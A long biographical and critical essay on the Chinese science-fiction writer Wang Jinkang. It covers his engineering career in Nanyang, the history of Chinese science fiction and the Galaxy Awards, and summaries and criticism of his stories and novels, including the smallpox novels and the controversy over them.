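# Wang Jinkang: from engineer in Nanyang to senior Chinese science-fiction author

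## Engineering career and the first story, 1948 to 1993

Wang Jinkang (王晋康), born in 1948, is a Chinese science-fiction writer who spent his working life as an engineer in Nanyang, a city in inland Henan province. He published his first story in 1993 and later became the leading prize-winner in Chinese science fiction. According to *Wang Jinkang reflects on 30 years shaping Chinese sci-fi* (Zhang, 2026), he has written 7.5 million words of science fiction and won 20 Galaxy Awards, China's oldest prize for the genre. In *科学 理性 哲学*, Xu (2022) counted 91 short stories and novellas up to 2019, 49 of them in the magazine Science Fiction World.

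People read Wang mostly for his ideas. His stories typically start with real science, often biology, and explore its effects on human beings, who do not always fare well. *Wang Jinkang 王晉康 1948-*, a short biography from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a melancholy style and a recurring plot in which more advanced forms of life replace humanity. Chinese critics often call his work philosophical science fiction.

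### School, farm and factory

The fullest account of Wang's early life is *王晋康* (Zhao, 2013), by fellow science-fiction writer Zhao Haihong. Zhao writes that Wang came top in both arts and sciences at secondary school and wanted to be a theoretical physicist. He could not go on to study physics because he finished school in 1966, just as Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval during which China suspended its university entrance examination.

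In 1968 he went to the Wulong commune in Xinye county, south of Nanyang, as one of the millions of school-leavers whom the state sent to work on the land. He farmed there until 1971, when he moved to an iron mine belonging to the Yunyang steelworks and worked as a pattern-maker. A pattern-maker carves wooden models of machine parts, which foundry workers press into sand to make molds for molten metal. In 1974 he moved to a diesel-engine plant in Nanyang. Short biographies describe his early work differently. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wang Jinkang* puts him in an iron foundry, while in Locus' *Spotlight on*, an interview with the American science-fiction magazine, Wang lists "miner" and "woodworker" among his old trades. His job as a pattern-maker in the mine's workshop explains all three descriptions.

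China restored the university entrance examination in 1977, and in 1978 Wang won a place in a power engineering department at Xi'an Jiaotong University, one of the country's main engineering schools. He was 29 and had been out of school for twelve years. He graduated in 1982.

Wang also wrote fiction at Xi'an, where Zhao reports that he read a great deal of modern literature and spent two years practising. He produced a dozen or so realistic short stories but published none of them. These stories complicate the usual account of Wang as an engineer who came to literature by accident, through telling his son bedtime stories. Zhao finds it hard to believe that a beginner wrote his first published story, and she explains it partly by this student work and partly by his age. Most writers who made their debut in Science Fiction World were young, whereas Wang had already lived through the Cultural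 Revolution and worked in a commune and on a factory floor.

Zhao gives Wang's birthplace as Zhenping, while *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* and the Library of Congress catalogue entry *Wang, Jinkang, 1948-* give Nanyang. Both are right, since Zhenping is a county administered by Nanyang, but Zhenping is more exact. In a 2002 novella, Wang made the hero a farm boy from Zhenping who plans to sail a ship around the universe.

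### Truck chassis for oil wells

After graduation Wang joined the Second Petroleum Machinery Plant in Nanyang, a factory under the Ministry of Petroleum that later became a company. He rose to senior engineer and served as deputy head of the plant's design institute. Zhao calls him the plant's pioneer in heavy chassis for special vehicles.

The special vehicles service oil wells that have already been drilled. A producing well needs repairs throughout its life: crews pull up the pipe, replace worn pumps, clear out sand and put everything back. The workover rig that does this lifting is needed at each well for only a few days or weeks, so manufacturers mount it on a truck. The truck is difficult to design because its chassis has to carry a folded steel mast and a heavy winch over bad roads, then serve as a stationary base while the winch hauls pipe out of the ground. Zhang dates Wang's pioneering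 work on these trucks to the 1980s.

His best-documented machine was a chassis for workover rigs in the desert, where a heavy truck also has to avoid sinking. Liu Cixin, author of *The Three-Body Problem*, the Chinese science-fiction novel best known abroad, described it in a tribute to Wang for the People's Daily in November 2026 (Liu, 2026, *刘慈欣人民日报撰文谈王晋康*). Liu says that Wang led the development of the chassis, that it filled a gap in what Chinese industry could make, and that it won a ministry-level prize for technological development. He gives no date, and Zhao's longer chronology leaves the prize out. A tribute by a friendly colleague is not an ideal source for an engineering award, but the claim fits everything else on record about Wang's job.

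Liu also says that Wang worked at the Henan Oilfield, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls him a leading petroleum engineer in the Nanyang oilfields. This is probably a mistake. A petroleum engineer, in the usual sense, plans wells and manages the flow of oil out of the rock, whereas Wang designed vehicles at a factory that supplied the people who did that work. The mistake is easy to make because the factory was in a city near an oilfield and the same ministry was in charge of both. Zhao names the plant and Wang's posts there, Zhang places him at a petroleum machinery factory, and Wang's own list of his jobs in a Locus interview ends with "design engineer", although the introduction to that interview calls him a petroleum engineer at the oilfield.

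He seems to have been technical by temperament as well as by profession. At a symposium in Beijing in September 2026, which Zhang covered, Wang described himself as "developmentally unbalanced", good at technical things, awkward with people and not much interested in salaries or promotion. He thought this had helped him, because it left him free to keep thinking about the questions that had fascinated him as a child.

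### Chinese science fiction before 1993

Chinese science fiction boomed while Wang was a student and had collapsed by the time he had settled in at the plant. He played no part in the boom or the collapse.

The boom began in August 1978, when People's Literature, the country's most authoritative literary magazine, printed Tong Enzheng's "Death Ray on Coral Island". Zhan (2014) explains in *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型* that science fiction in the People's Republic had until then mostly been a way of teaching science to children. Tong's story was for adults and taught no particular facts, and science popularisers objected to it. From 1979 to 1983, newspapers and magazines carried the quarrel over whether the genre belonged to science or to literature. Publishers brought out more translated science fiction between 1979 and 1984 than in the previous seventy-odd years of the century. Chinese writers, led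 by Ye Yonglie, took up detective plots and found a large audience.

During this quarrel, in 1981, Ye published a story about a ruthless egoist who has himself cloned, and whose clone grows up just as selfish and murders him for money. Critics in the China Youth Daily asked what would become of humanity's bright future if science led to such things. Zhan thinks the story conflicted with official doctrine. After the Cultural Revolution, the state had based its programme on science as the engine of progress, and a writer who imagined science turning out badly could have his politics questioned. Twelve years later, Wang made his debut with a story in which people with computer chips in their brains displace ordinary humans, and the magazine's editors gave it a prize.

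The campaign against "spiritual pollution" came in between. Conservatives in the Communist Party ran it from October 1983 to early 1984, and the phrase was vague enough to cover most liberal or Western influences on culture. Among writers on popular science, science fiction was the main target. Senior figures condemned it at two meetings of the China Science Writers Association in October and November, and on 5 November an article in the People's Daily accused a very small number of stories of bad political tendencies. Zhan argues that the two sides in the quarrel had been fairly evenly matched until then. After that, only one side could speak, and the number of new stories dropped sharply.

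A campaign of a few months does not explain a slump of several years, and Zhan gives two further causes. First, the leading writers left the genre. Zheng Wenguang had already stopped after a stroke in April 1983, Tong Enzheng was tired of arguing and looked for other outlets for his imagination, and Ye Yonglie turned to biography. Second, magazines lost government funding. In December 1984 the State Council, China's cabinet, ended subsidies for literary magazines run by local governments below the provincial level and told the others to start covering their own costs. Several science-fiction periodicals closed under the combined pressure. Only two magazines in the country still published the genre in 1985, and only one did in 1986.

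Wang told Locus that Chinese science fiction "nearly halted in the late 1980s" and that the writers who came after, the so-called new generation to which he belongs, started almost from scratch. Zhan agrees with him on the dates. "From scratch" is a little strong, since Zhan shows that the writers who held on in the later 1980s moved closer to literary fiction, and the new-generation writers Han Song and He Hongwei had published notable stories by 1992. But it is a fair description of the market, because someone who wrote a science-fiction story in Henan in 1992 had more or less one place to send it.

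That place was in Chengdu, in the south-west. The magazine had started there in 1979 as Science Literature & Art, and took the name Science Fiction World in 1991. It went on to train a generation of writers, according to Lu, Yin and Xu (2026) in *中国科幻的下一章*, and in 2006 it was the first to serialise *The Three-Body Problem*. Its later importance was not obvious at the beginning of the 1990s. TMTPost's *万万没想到！中国科幻，122岁啦*, a popular history, dates the genre's take-off to the magazine's redesign in 1993, when the editors filled the back cover with a stereogram, a patterned picture in which a three-dimensional image appears if you stare for long enough.

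The magazine also ran the Galaxy Award, which it had set up in 1986 with Tree of Wisdom, the other surviving periodical. It continued the award alone after Tree of Wisdom closed, and from 1991 the award was annual. In Wang's early years a jury graded the winning stories, with a first prize and, in some years, a "special prize" above it. The judges could also withhold an award, and they gave no first prize at the last edition before Wang's debut. They still withhold awards. Li (2026) reported in *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer* that nobody won the prize for best novel at the 37th edition, in September 2026. By then the award had separate categories for short stories, novelettes, books and newcomers.

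For a writer starting out in 1993, Science Fiction World was both the publisher and the prize-giver. A Galaxy Award in those years is strong evidence of how the magazine regarded an author, but it is a weaker guide to how he would have done against competition from other magazines, because there was hardly any.

### The bedtime story

In 1992 Wang was making up stories for his ten-year-old son, who often told him they were bad. One evening he tried a story about an astronaut who returns after two centuries to an Earth where people look the same but have machine intelligence in their heads. The boy said this one was good and asked whether his father had invented it or read it somewhere. Wang recounted this in a 2011 interview with The World of Chinese, an English-language magazine. He wrote the story out in two days. He had never heard of any science-fiction magazine, but he came across Science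 Fiction World by chance at a street vendor's and mailed the manuscript to the magazine without thinking much about it.

The anecdote depends on Wang's memory and seems polished by retelling, but it dates back to at least 1994. Zhao found a version from that year in the China Petroleum News, the newspaper of Wang's industry, under a headline about a ten-year-old who unwittingly pushed his father into becoming a science-fiction star.

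The son's approval and the copy on the vendor's stall were luck, but Wang had been moving toward writing for some time. By his account, the editors wrote back that the story "took our breath away" and asked for more, and he produced two more in three days, which they also published. He said he could work that fast because the stories had been in his head for years. He told the 2026 symposium that science fiction had given him an outlet for the scientist he had once hoped to become. He had also written unpublished stories in Xi'an, so his son seems to have prompted him to submit his work more than to start writing.

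Many accounts, including those of Zhang and Liu, say that he was 45 at the time, which is the figure one gets by subtracting his birth year, 1948, from 1993. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and Locus say 44. Both the Encyclopedia and the Library of Congress give his date of birth as 24 November 1948, the Library citing Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. If that is correct, he was 44 when the story came out, six months before his 45th birthday, and younger still when he told it to his son.

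Science Fiction World published the story as "Adam's Return" in its May 1993 issue, and it won a first prize in that year's Galaxy Awards.

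## Magazine stories and Galaxy Awards

"Adam's Return" already follows the plan of most of Wang's short fiction. He told Locus that he usually begins with an idea and works out the story and characters afterwards. The idea tends to be a single scientific premise, and he builds a detective plot, a trial or some other mystery around it. Near the end, somebody has to make a choice that depends on how seriously they take the premise. Zhao reports that Wang regards science fiction as popular entertainment and thinks philosophy in a story is lifeless without a good plot.

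### "Adam's Return"

The astronaut in the bedtime story is Wang Yadang, whose given name is Chinese for Adam. He has been away for 202 years, and nearly everyone on Earth is now a new intelligent human, with a chip in the brain. Qian Renjie, the elderly brain scientist who created the new intelligent humans, is one of the few who have refused the chip.

Qian wants to overthrow them. An unaltered brain cannot outthink an altered one, so he hints that the only way to find their weak point is to take the chip and use their own intelligence against them. He calls this using base means for a noble end. Adam agrees, though he expects to fail. Once he has the chip, he finds the plot ridiculous and thinks that he and Qian were like the last two old monkeys in the world who refused to use fire. The story ends with Adam, now a new intelligent human himself, sighing over the twilight of the old civilisation.

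Zhao finds the first half fairly conventional but the ending a real departure, since readers of such stories expected humanity to win. She also admires the story's calm. Nobody rants, even while the two men are conspiring, and Wang compares his hero to Li Ling, a Han dynasty general who lived out his life among the Xiongnu nomads after they captured him in 99 BC. Yao (2016), in *Break Away from the Shackle of Predestined Road*, treats leaving, returning and the search for roots as the story's main themes, and traces the bleak tone of Wang's later work to this story.

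Xu is more interested in the science. She notes how much of it Wang fits into a short text, including a plasma-driven ship, deep-frozen travellers, the mental after-effects of thawing, DNA repair and computers with biological parts. She reads Adam's change of mind as a victory for the scientific attitude over the limits of human vision, and credits Wang with passing up a more sentimental ending.

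That reading relies on Adam's judgement after the operation, when he may have understood something he could not see before, or may simply have changed sides. The comparison with fire works only if the chip is a tool and does not also change what its owner wants. Qian's plan ran this risk from the start, because anyone clever enough to carry it out might no longer want to.

### "The Song of Life"

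Two years later Wang returned to the same question in "The Song of Life" (1995), a story involving a robot. Its premise is that the will to survive has a material form, so machines can have it as well as living things. Zhao says that no Chinese science-fiction writer had used the idea before. In a 2019 interview with the Yangcheng Evening News, *王晋康:中国科幻文学 将到达新的高度*, Wang recalled going to Peking University's school of life sciences to research it and needing personal connections to get a hearing. At the time, he said, scientists and science-fiction writers had almost no contact.

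The robot, Yuanyuan, lives as the young son of the scientist Kong Zhaoren and the little brother of Kong's adult daughter. Once he has a drive to survive, he could become the ancestor of a new kind of humanity with inborn advantages that people cannot match. Kong turns a gun on him. In Xu's summary Kong fires, while Zhao mentions only that he lets the gun drop. The daughter, who had tried to protect Yuanyuan, picks it up in anguish and goes to kill the robot. According to Zhao, she hopes to gain humanity a little time but does not expect to save it in the long run.

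The critics also disagree about the daughter's name, which Zhao gives as Kong Zheyun and Xu as Kong Xianyun. Xu is almost certainly right, because families that trace their descent from Confucius use a fixed list that assigns each generation one character for its given names. Xian comes directly after Zhao, the character in the father's name.

Zhao describes the two stories as opposite answers to the question of what the old humanity should do when a new one is about to replace it. The answers differ largely because the situations do. Adam can join the winners, but nobody in the Kong family can become a robot, so for them going along with history means that people disappear. Adam also arrives when the contest is over, while the Kongs face a single robot and one bullet might still make a difference. The daughter, unlike Adam, decides with the brain she was born with.

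A simple explanation for the daughter's decision is that she wants her own kind to go on living, which is the same drive that makes Yuanyuan dangerous. Xu gives a more complicated one, treating the decision as a triumph of reason over affection. Xu cites a passage that describes life as a temporary, local reduction of entropy, or disorder, and death as merely the end of it, along with an image of an ageing cat calmly eating her own young.

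The story won the special prize for 1995, and critics generally consider it Wang's best short work of the decade. Yao Haijun, editor-in-chief of Science Fiction World, wrote that it changed the face of Chinese science fiction.

### Other stories of the 1990s

"Heaven's Fire" (1994) is the most personal of the early stories. Its hero, Lin Tiansheng, is a frail, withdrawn youth with a large head, whose family has the wrong political background during the Cultural Revolution. He doubts what everyone else accepts, reconsiders the old tale of walking through walls, and dies proving that matter is infinitely divisible. The physics is speculative, since nobody has found parts inside an electron or a quark. Zhao sees the young Wang in Lin, and thinks readers responded to the contrast between a boy who dies for science and a country that had given it up.

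In "Seven Layers" (1997), a Chinese student, Xiao Gan, visits the American base where his brother-in-law works. The base has an electronic "shell" that places its wearer in a virtual world, and Xiao Gan can win $10,000 by finding a flaw in the illusion. After putting the shell on and taking it off repeatedly, he can no longer tell which world is real. He insists on going home to China, where his family and home town restore his sense of himself, but then he notices a small detail that makes him doubt again. When the film *Inception* came out in 2010, Liu Cixin telephoned Wang to say how similar it was to the story.

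Zhao complains that Wang's foreign settings are schematic and seem to come from films and old Chinese propaganda about the West. Wang conceded that writers of his generation lacked the information and experience to write them well. This matters little in "Seven Layers", where a thin, flashy America could well be a simulation.

"Leopard", which Science Fiction World ran in June and July 1998, is a thriller and courtroom drama. At the Athens Olympics, then six years away, the sprinter Xie Baofei beats the 100-metre world record by a huge margin. An informant, later revealed to be Xie's father, a geneticist, tells the sports journalist Fei Xinwu and the retired athlete Tian Yanbao that Xie carries genes from an African cheetah, an animal whose Chinese name contains the word for leopard. On the night of a full moon, Xie savages and kills his girlfriend, who is Tian's cousin, and Tian strangles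 him.

At Tian's trial, his lawyer argues that the victim was not human and that the law on murder does not apply. Tian goes free. The father argues in the same courtroom that no sharp line divides people from animals and that mixing them is progress. His argument would undermine the defence, which depends on such a line, and Wang lets both men speak at length. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction summarises the plot rather differently, with an athlete who has a bonus deal from his sponsors taking leopard genes as a form of doping and raping a fan. Zhao's account is much more detailed, and Xu also says the sprinter kills his lover under a full moon, so their version is safer to follow.

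In the quieter "The Beekeeper" (1999), Lin Da, a promising young scientist, visits a beekeeper several times and then kills himself, leaving the message "don't wake the bees". The story is based on holism, the idea that a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. A single bee knows very little, yet the hive behaves intelligently, and no bee can understand the hive or the man who keeps it. Lin seems to have concluded that people are in the same position with respect to a higher intelligence, which Zhao identifies as the computer network. Wang tells the story partly through the police investigation and partly through Lin's thoughts, and never confirms that Lin was right. Readers paid the story little attention at the time, but Zhao ranks it among Wang's most representative works. It benefits from letting readers consider the idea without a scientist's speech to explain it.

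### Six awards in a row, and a withdrawal

Wang won a Galaxy Award every year from 1993 to 1998.

| Year | Story | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | "Adam's Return" | First prize |
| 1994 | "Heaven's Fire" | Special prize |
| 1995 | "The Song of Life" | Special prize |
| 1996 | "Sinai Nightmare" (西奈噩梦) | First prize |
| 1997 | "Seven Layers" | First prize |
| 1998 | "Leopard" | Special prize |

Wang did not always take the top prize. Xing He's "Duel on the Internet" took the special prize in 1996, and Lu Yang's "The Black Hole's Kiss" took it in 1997. For many years, only work published by Science Fiction World was eligible, according to Amazing Stories' *Report on the Award Ceremony of the 25th Galaxy Awards*. Within that field, no other writer came close to him. Yao Haijun called the 1990s the "Wang Jinkang era", and Zhao, who was reading and writing science fiction at the time, says that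 Wang's work made up half of the genre in China.

Besides the 49 stories and novellas in Science Fiction World, Xu counts 42 that appeared elsewhere, some in its smaller rival Science Fiction King (科幻大王). Wang had more time to write after 1997, when he retired from the petroleum industry.

In 1999 Wang asked the jury to leave him out of the competition to encourage newcomers. This suited the magazine, which was deliberately training a succession of professional authors in these years, according to Lü and Fang's *1991—2006 年《科幻世界》科幻文学生产机制发展流变研究* (2025). Zhao, who reports the withdrawal, also benefited from it most directly, since her "Jocasta" won the special prize that year. Liu Cixin won his first Galaxy Award at the same edition, for "With Her Eyes". Wang then took a break from writing.

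### Seeds on Earth and on Mercury

He returned in October 2001 with 替天行道, roughly "Acting on Heaven's Behalf". In the story, Ji Ming, who once dreamed of a green card, works for an international seed company. He goes back to his home district to sell genetically modified seed with a "suicide gene", which stops farmers from growing next year's crop from this year's grain. The gene spreads to other plants and causes an ecological crisis. Ji keeps contacting senior managers, gets no sensible reply and narrowly escapes an assassin. He finally resorts to a car bomb and dies in the protest. As he dies, the wrinkled face of an old local farmer becomes the face of God, who condemns the company for a crime against life.

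The biology is the story's weak point. Pollen could carry such a gene into a neighbouring field, but plants that cannot reproduce are unlikely to pass it on for long. Wang's moral argument does not depend on the catastrophe, though. He distinguishes what is reasonable in the short term under society's rules, such as a company protecting its product, from what is reasonable in the long term under God's rules. Zhao admits that the story has an "anti-science" side but defends it by arguing that doubt is part of science. She also considers Ji, a compromised salesman, more complex and believable than the scientists in Wang's earlier fiction. The story won a Galaxy Award.

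In May 2002 Science Fiction World ran a special feature on Wang with two new novellas. One, 新安魂曲 ("New Requiem"), is about Zhou Hanyu, the farm boy from Zhenping. It builds on Einstein's suggestion that space may be finite and curve back on itself, in which case a ship that keeps going straight will eventually come home. Zhou campaigns for such a voyage for 74 years, then leaves with a gifted young couple. He dies on the way, and the ship returns after 18 billion years with the couple and their newborn child.

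The other was "Seeds of Mercury", which won that year's Galaxy Award and was nominated for a Hugo long afterwards. It has two plots, one set on Earth and one on Mercury.

The first begins in 2034. Chen Yizhe, a young businessman, inherits a laboratory from his aunt Sha Wu. She had created microscopic metal creatures that live in molten metal, and had kept them alive with private money that has now run out. She wanted someone to release them in lakes of liquid metal on Mercury, where they might evolve over a vast period into a civilisation. Chen argues on television that humanity is lonely and could use a brother. Hong Qiyan, a severely disabled billionaire whom people have always treated as a freak, offers his whole fortune on condition that he goes along. He will lie frozen in the ice at Mercury's pole and wake every ten million years to check on the creatures. Mercury does have polar ice,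 in craters that sunlight never reaches, but the metal lakes are invented.

The second plot takes place about a billion years later. The creatures' descendants have metal bodies, feed on light and talk in binary code by blinking. They worship Sha Wu as their creator and Hong as her incarnation. According to their scripture, Hong wakes every 41.52 million Mercury years, which is ten million Earth years, since Mercury orbits the sun 4.152 times in an Earth year.

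The scientist Tu Lala leads an expedition to the dark pole and finds the sleeping Hong. He stays behind to study the site and discovers instructions for waking Hong safely, but his energy runs out and he collapses. Others can revive him with light, but their religion casts out anyone revived this way. When he tries to warn the crowd, his former student Qi Kaka exposes him and the faithful beat him senseless. They bring Hong out of the cold, and the heat destroys him at once. Qi Kaka announces in a panic that Hong was a false god, and later becomes pope. A small sect keeps Hong's charred skull, collects whatever survives of science, and teaches that its people bear the sin of killing their father.

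Wang told Locus that the Earth half is a Confucian story and the Mercury half a biblical one, based on medieval Europe. He compared Tu Lala to Giordano Bruno, the philosopher whom the Roman Inquisition burned in 1600. He also said that the work expressed his hope that human love could extend to other civilisations. The story expresses that hope harshly, because Hong's kindness is genuine but still gives the people of Mercury a god to kill. Zhao reads the plot as also suggesting that religions may begin as distorted memories of real events.

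Later stories include "The Reincarnated Giant" (2005), a satire that Wang published under the pen name Shi Buyu. An ageing tycoon avoids inheritance tax by having surgeons move his brain into the body of a baby born without one. His greed becomes an infant's hunger, and he grows so large that he has to live at sea, where whales nurse him until he starves to death. In "Alive" (活着, 2008), a terminally ill boy who watches the stars discovers that the universe has begun to shrink. The alarm proves false, but by then people have had to think about how to live with no prospect of escape.

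### Ten, fourteen or twenty awards

The Chinese University of Hong Kong's biography credits Wang with ten Galaxy Awards, Xu credits him with 14, and Zhang, writing in 2026, credits him with 20. The totals differ mostly because the accounts date from different years and their writers differ on what counts as an award.

Wang had won ten Galaxy Awards by 2008. After the first six, he won for 替天行道 in 2001, "Seeds of Mercury" in 2002, "Ultimate Explosion" in 2006 and "Alive" in 2008. The Hong Kong biography gives a total of ten but mentions a prize from 2012, so its total was probably already out of date when it appeared.

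Four more works bring the total to 14: a story about the laws of time travel in 2009, the novels *We, Together* and *Escaping the Mother Universe*, and the short story "Tiantu" (天图) at the 29th edition. This counts one award per winning work, and three separate book prizes raise the total to 17. File 770's *China's Galaxy Awards at 25* records that *Escaping the Mother Universe* was named both best novel and best original book at the 25th edition. Locus' *2017 Galaxy Awards* (2017) lists his novel *Mother Heaven and Father Earth* as best Chinese book at the 28th, and his novel 宇宙晶卵 won the same prize at the 31st.

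The 18th is the lifetime achievement award, which Xu mentions separately from her 14. Wang received it at the 30th Galaxy Awards, in Chengdu in November 2019. He was the second writer to receive it, after Zheng Wenguang, and the first in twenty years. He told the Yangcheng Evening News that the organisers were perhaps putting a full stop to his career. The remaining two of Zhang's 20 may be minor or more recent prizes.

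## The novels, 1997 to 2024

Wang's novels explore the same questions as his short stories and often reuse their plots. Xu dates his turn to long fiction to 2003, although he had published some longer books before then, including 生死平衡 ("The Balance of Life and Death") in 1997. Her claim that the novel-writing period hardly overlapped with his short-story period is overstated, because Wang was still winning Galaxy Awards for stories in 2009, and she herself treats short fiction as his main work until that year.

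Children's publishers issued many of these books. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists a children's press in Nanjing as the publisher of 生死平衡 and one in Fuzhou as the publisher of *Ant Life*, a novel about the Cultural Revolution. This helps explain some of the complaints Wang received. Zhao reports that readers objected to the sexual material in "Leopard" and other works because they thought of science fiction as reading for the young, although the material was mild by the standards of Chinese literary fiction.

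### From short to long

Wang often expanded his stories, sometimes twice, keeping the main plot and giving the characters more to argue about. "Lagrange Graveyard" (1997) is about disposing of nuclear warheads in space, where terrorists try to collect them. Wang expanded it into a novella and then a novel, 奔向太阳 ("Toward the Sun"). The novel's title seems to come from the novella's ending, in which the hero, Lu Ke, flies into the sun with the bombs.

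Wang expanded another story, 追杀 ("Hunted"), into the short novel 追杀K星人, published as a book in 1999. People on Earth fear an attack from planet K, so they decide to kill anyone the aliens may have implanted with instructions. In the longer version, Wang shows the hunt from the aliens' side and portrays the humans unfavorably.

The third case is 死亡大奖 ("Death Prize"), a detective story. Si Ming, who belongs to an anti-science organisation, sets out to kill people with genes for fatal hereditary diseases before they can pass the genes on. He believes he is restoring a natural order that science has damaged. Xu detects some sympathy for him in the writing. When Wang developed the story into *The Cross*, he kept the secret organisation and its concern for the species, but gave its members a less murderous plan.

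Xu thinks the novels go much deeper than the stories they came from, but concedes that Wang's characters and narrative technique are not always outstanding. The extra length suits his arguments better than his mysteries, which work best when he reveals them quickly.

### New humans

Wang told Xu in 2020 that he learned how to write novels by writing four books about altered people, called the "new human" series. 豹人 ("Leopard Man") expands "Leopard". *Humanoid* (2003) deals with the ethical line between people and "non-people". 癌人 ("Cancer Man") is about whether cloning is a gift from God or from Satan. In 海豚人 ("Dolphin Man"), scientists mix human and animal genes to produce people who can live in a changed environment, but ordinary people find them hard to accept.

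The lawyer and the geneticist in "Leopard" had already argued over whether such a creature counts as human. In the series, Wang raises that question about one kind of body after another. Liu quotes a question from *Humanoid* about whether a beavers' dam could stop humanity's great ships. He takes this as typical of Wang, in whose books science always wins in the end, at a heavy price. Liu adds that Wang also worried that science could burn everything down.

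Wang wrote several stand-alone novels after the series. Besides *Ant Life*, *The Cross* and *We, Together*, Xu lists 古蜀 ("Ancient Shu") and 血祭 ("Blood Sacrifice"). "Blood Sacrifice" is about the Qiang, a people of western China, and the ancient culture of Shu, in what is now Sichuan. It includes a detective plot, archaeology, linguistics, genetics, totem worship and supernatural powers.

### Two novels about smallpox

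生死平衡 is an adventure story based on a medical theory. The hero, Huangfu Lin, is a swaggering folk doctor who charges each patient half a year's income, so the poor pay almost nothing and the rich pay a fortune. According to Shi's *基于“生态平衡”的灾疫预言* (2021), the main action takes place in Kuwait. Huangfu cures the prime minister's son with his family's secret injection and falls deeply in love with the prime minister's daughter, whose temper makes the courtship combative.

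The dictator of a nearby country then spreads smallpox in Kuwait, hoping to win a war without fighting. Doctors can vaccinate people who have not caught the disease but have no cure for those who have. Huangfu's injection stimulates the body's immune system and defeats the attack. The enemy later captures Huangfu, who has a chance to kill the dictator while pretending to treat him but gives him the real medicine.

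Wang calls the theory "balance medicine". He argues that people should rely on their immune systems and live in a stable balance with germs instead of trying to exterminate them. In his view, medical treatment has slowed the evolution of human immunity, and wiping out one germ may leave a gap for another that the immune system is unprepared for.

*The Cross* (2009) treats the same idea at greater length and more seriously. Its heroine, Mei Yin, belongs to a secret scientific society called the Cross, whose members doubt that humanity has the right to decide which species are enemies and eradicate them. After the Soviet Union collapses, a Russian researcher helps her obtain smallpox virus from a laboratory and later kills himself out of guilt. Mei smuggles the virus into China, builds a biological products factory as cover, and spends years breeding a weaker strain.

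She also gives her savings to an orphanage, where the children see her as a perfect mother. She puts the weakened virus on the cake at the birthday party of Xiaoxue, her favourite. The outbreak scars Xiaoxue's face and kills a man called Old Ma. Mei goes to prison, but the public gradually accepts her ideas. Years later, terrorists pretending to film a perfume advertisement spray ordinary smallpox over Japan from aircraft. Mei's family helps the country survive with techniques developed from her work.

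Zhao thinks Mei is too perfect to be quite believable, since she is a brilliant scientist, a devoted mother and a beauty, and knows kung fu. Zhao's plot summary is safer to rely on than the one in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which has a biological weapon wiping out the population of the United States. In Zhao's summary, an attack on America sets off a worldwide panic, and the novel's main events take place in China and Japan.

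The society calls its strategy "low-intensity arson", by analogy with forest management. If rangers put out every small fire, dead wood builds up until a spark can burn down the whole forest, so it may be better to light small fires on purpose. The Cross likewise wants mild smallpox to circulate so that people keep some immunity, the virus stays in nature, and the two adapt to each other.

### The charge of "fascism"

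生死平衡 caused a long argument online. Xu reports that some readers called Wang's view hasty and others called it "dangerous thinking" or "fascism". Those readers could also object to *The Cross*, where Wang wrote that God cares for the group and not for the individual, and that this is God's great love. In Zhao's terms, Wang ranks the species' "large right to survive" above each person's "small right to survive".

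Wang had already made part of his defence in an afterword to 生死平衡. He said the book was science fiction and should not be read as a medical treatise, and that he wanted the direction of the thinking to be right but did not insist that every medical detail be accurate. Zhao agrees, and says readers who accused Wang of promoting a quack's cure-all had confused fiction with research. Xu reports that Wang also responded fiercely to his critics, but does not give his arguments.

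The afterword answers the complaint about the miracle injection fairly well. A novelist may invent a drug, just as he may invent a spaceship. But the people who talked about fascism were objecting to the direction of the thinking, which Wang said was right.

Some of his science is reasonable. Countries stopped vaccinating the public once smallpox was gone, so most younger people have no protection if somebody releases it. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Zhao says scientists who discussed *The Cross* found some scientific basis for its ideas.

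The claim about evolution is much more troubling. Human resistance to a disease evolves largely because people who lack it die before they have children. If medicine has slowed this process, it has done so by saving these people. Wang can fairly say that this might weaken the species over a very long time, but then he needs to explain who should go without treatment. Si Ming in "Death Prize" had a monstrous answer. Huangfu behaves better than his theory requires, because he treats everybody, including his enemy.

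Shi's simpler objection is that modern medicine has never ignored the immune system. Vaccines work by training it. The standard smallpox vaccine contains a related, milder virus, so doctors could have protected the people of Japan without letting smallpox circulate. The happy ending also obscures a risk in Mei's release. A weakened virus can mutate as it spreads and become dangerous again, as some oral polio vaccine strains have.

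Mei never asked for volunteers, which would have been a problem even if her plan had been medically sound. Shi argues that Mei's success cannot settle whether the good of humanity entitled her to override other people's wishes. Wang does take this objection seriously. In the novel a child is disfigured, a man is killed and Mei goes to prison, but Wang then has terrorists' actions prove her right.

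Shi, writing in early 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic, noticed that the approach in *The Cross* is close to "herd immunity", in the sense of letting an infection spread until enough people are immune. Shi admires the novels as warnings about humanity's relationship with nature but thinks their ideas should not guide epidemic policy. An immune-boosting drug would also raise the question of who gets it first and who can afford it. Huangfu's sliding scale of fees is generous, but a health service cannot depend on individual generosity.

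### *Ant Life* and the limits of altruism

In *The Cross*, a few people decide what others must sacrifice for the group. Two years earlier, in *Ant Life* (2007), Wang had imagined a drug that would make everyone willing to make sacrifices. During the Cultural Revolution, the authorities banish a scientist to the countryside, where he perfects an "altruism serum" extracted from ants. People on a work farm receive it. The result should be a utopia, but according to the Encyclopedia's summary, politics leads the people in charge to drag it into anarchy.

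Wang knew the setting well from his three years on the commune in Xinye. Zhao thinks this shows in Qiuyun, one of Wang's most successful female characters, whom Wang based on young women he knew there. Zhao also singles out the novel for its purely literary language. Xu compares it with the mainstream Chinese fiction that looked back critically on the political campaigns of the Mao years.

The Cultural Revolution is a good test for the serum because its leaders were already demanding selflessness from everyone. The drug would produce the selflessness that slogans and punishment had not. It would also make people less able to resist a selfish leader, because they could not put themselves first. Even a well-meaning leader would hear few complaints when he made a mistake. And a person who behaves generously because of an injection has not chosen to be generous.

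Ants are less altruistic than one would expect from the serum. Workers give up their own reproduction to serve a colony made up mostly of close relatives, but their altruism generally doesn't extend to other colonies, and the colonies of many species fight their neighbours to the death.

Wang built *We, Together* (2011) around a boundary of this kind. The God of the novel is an alien whose people once spread life and civilisation to other worlds out of love. He raised the level of life on Earth and stayed for ages to look after it. The effort exhausted his home planet, and one of the civilisations his people had planted destroyed it. Long afterwards, his people recover and choose Earth for their rebirth, and God helps humanity fight them.

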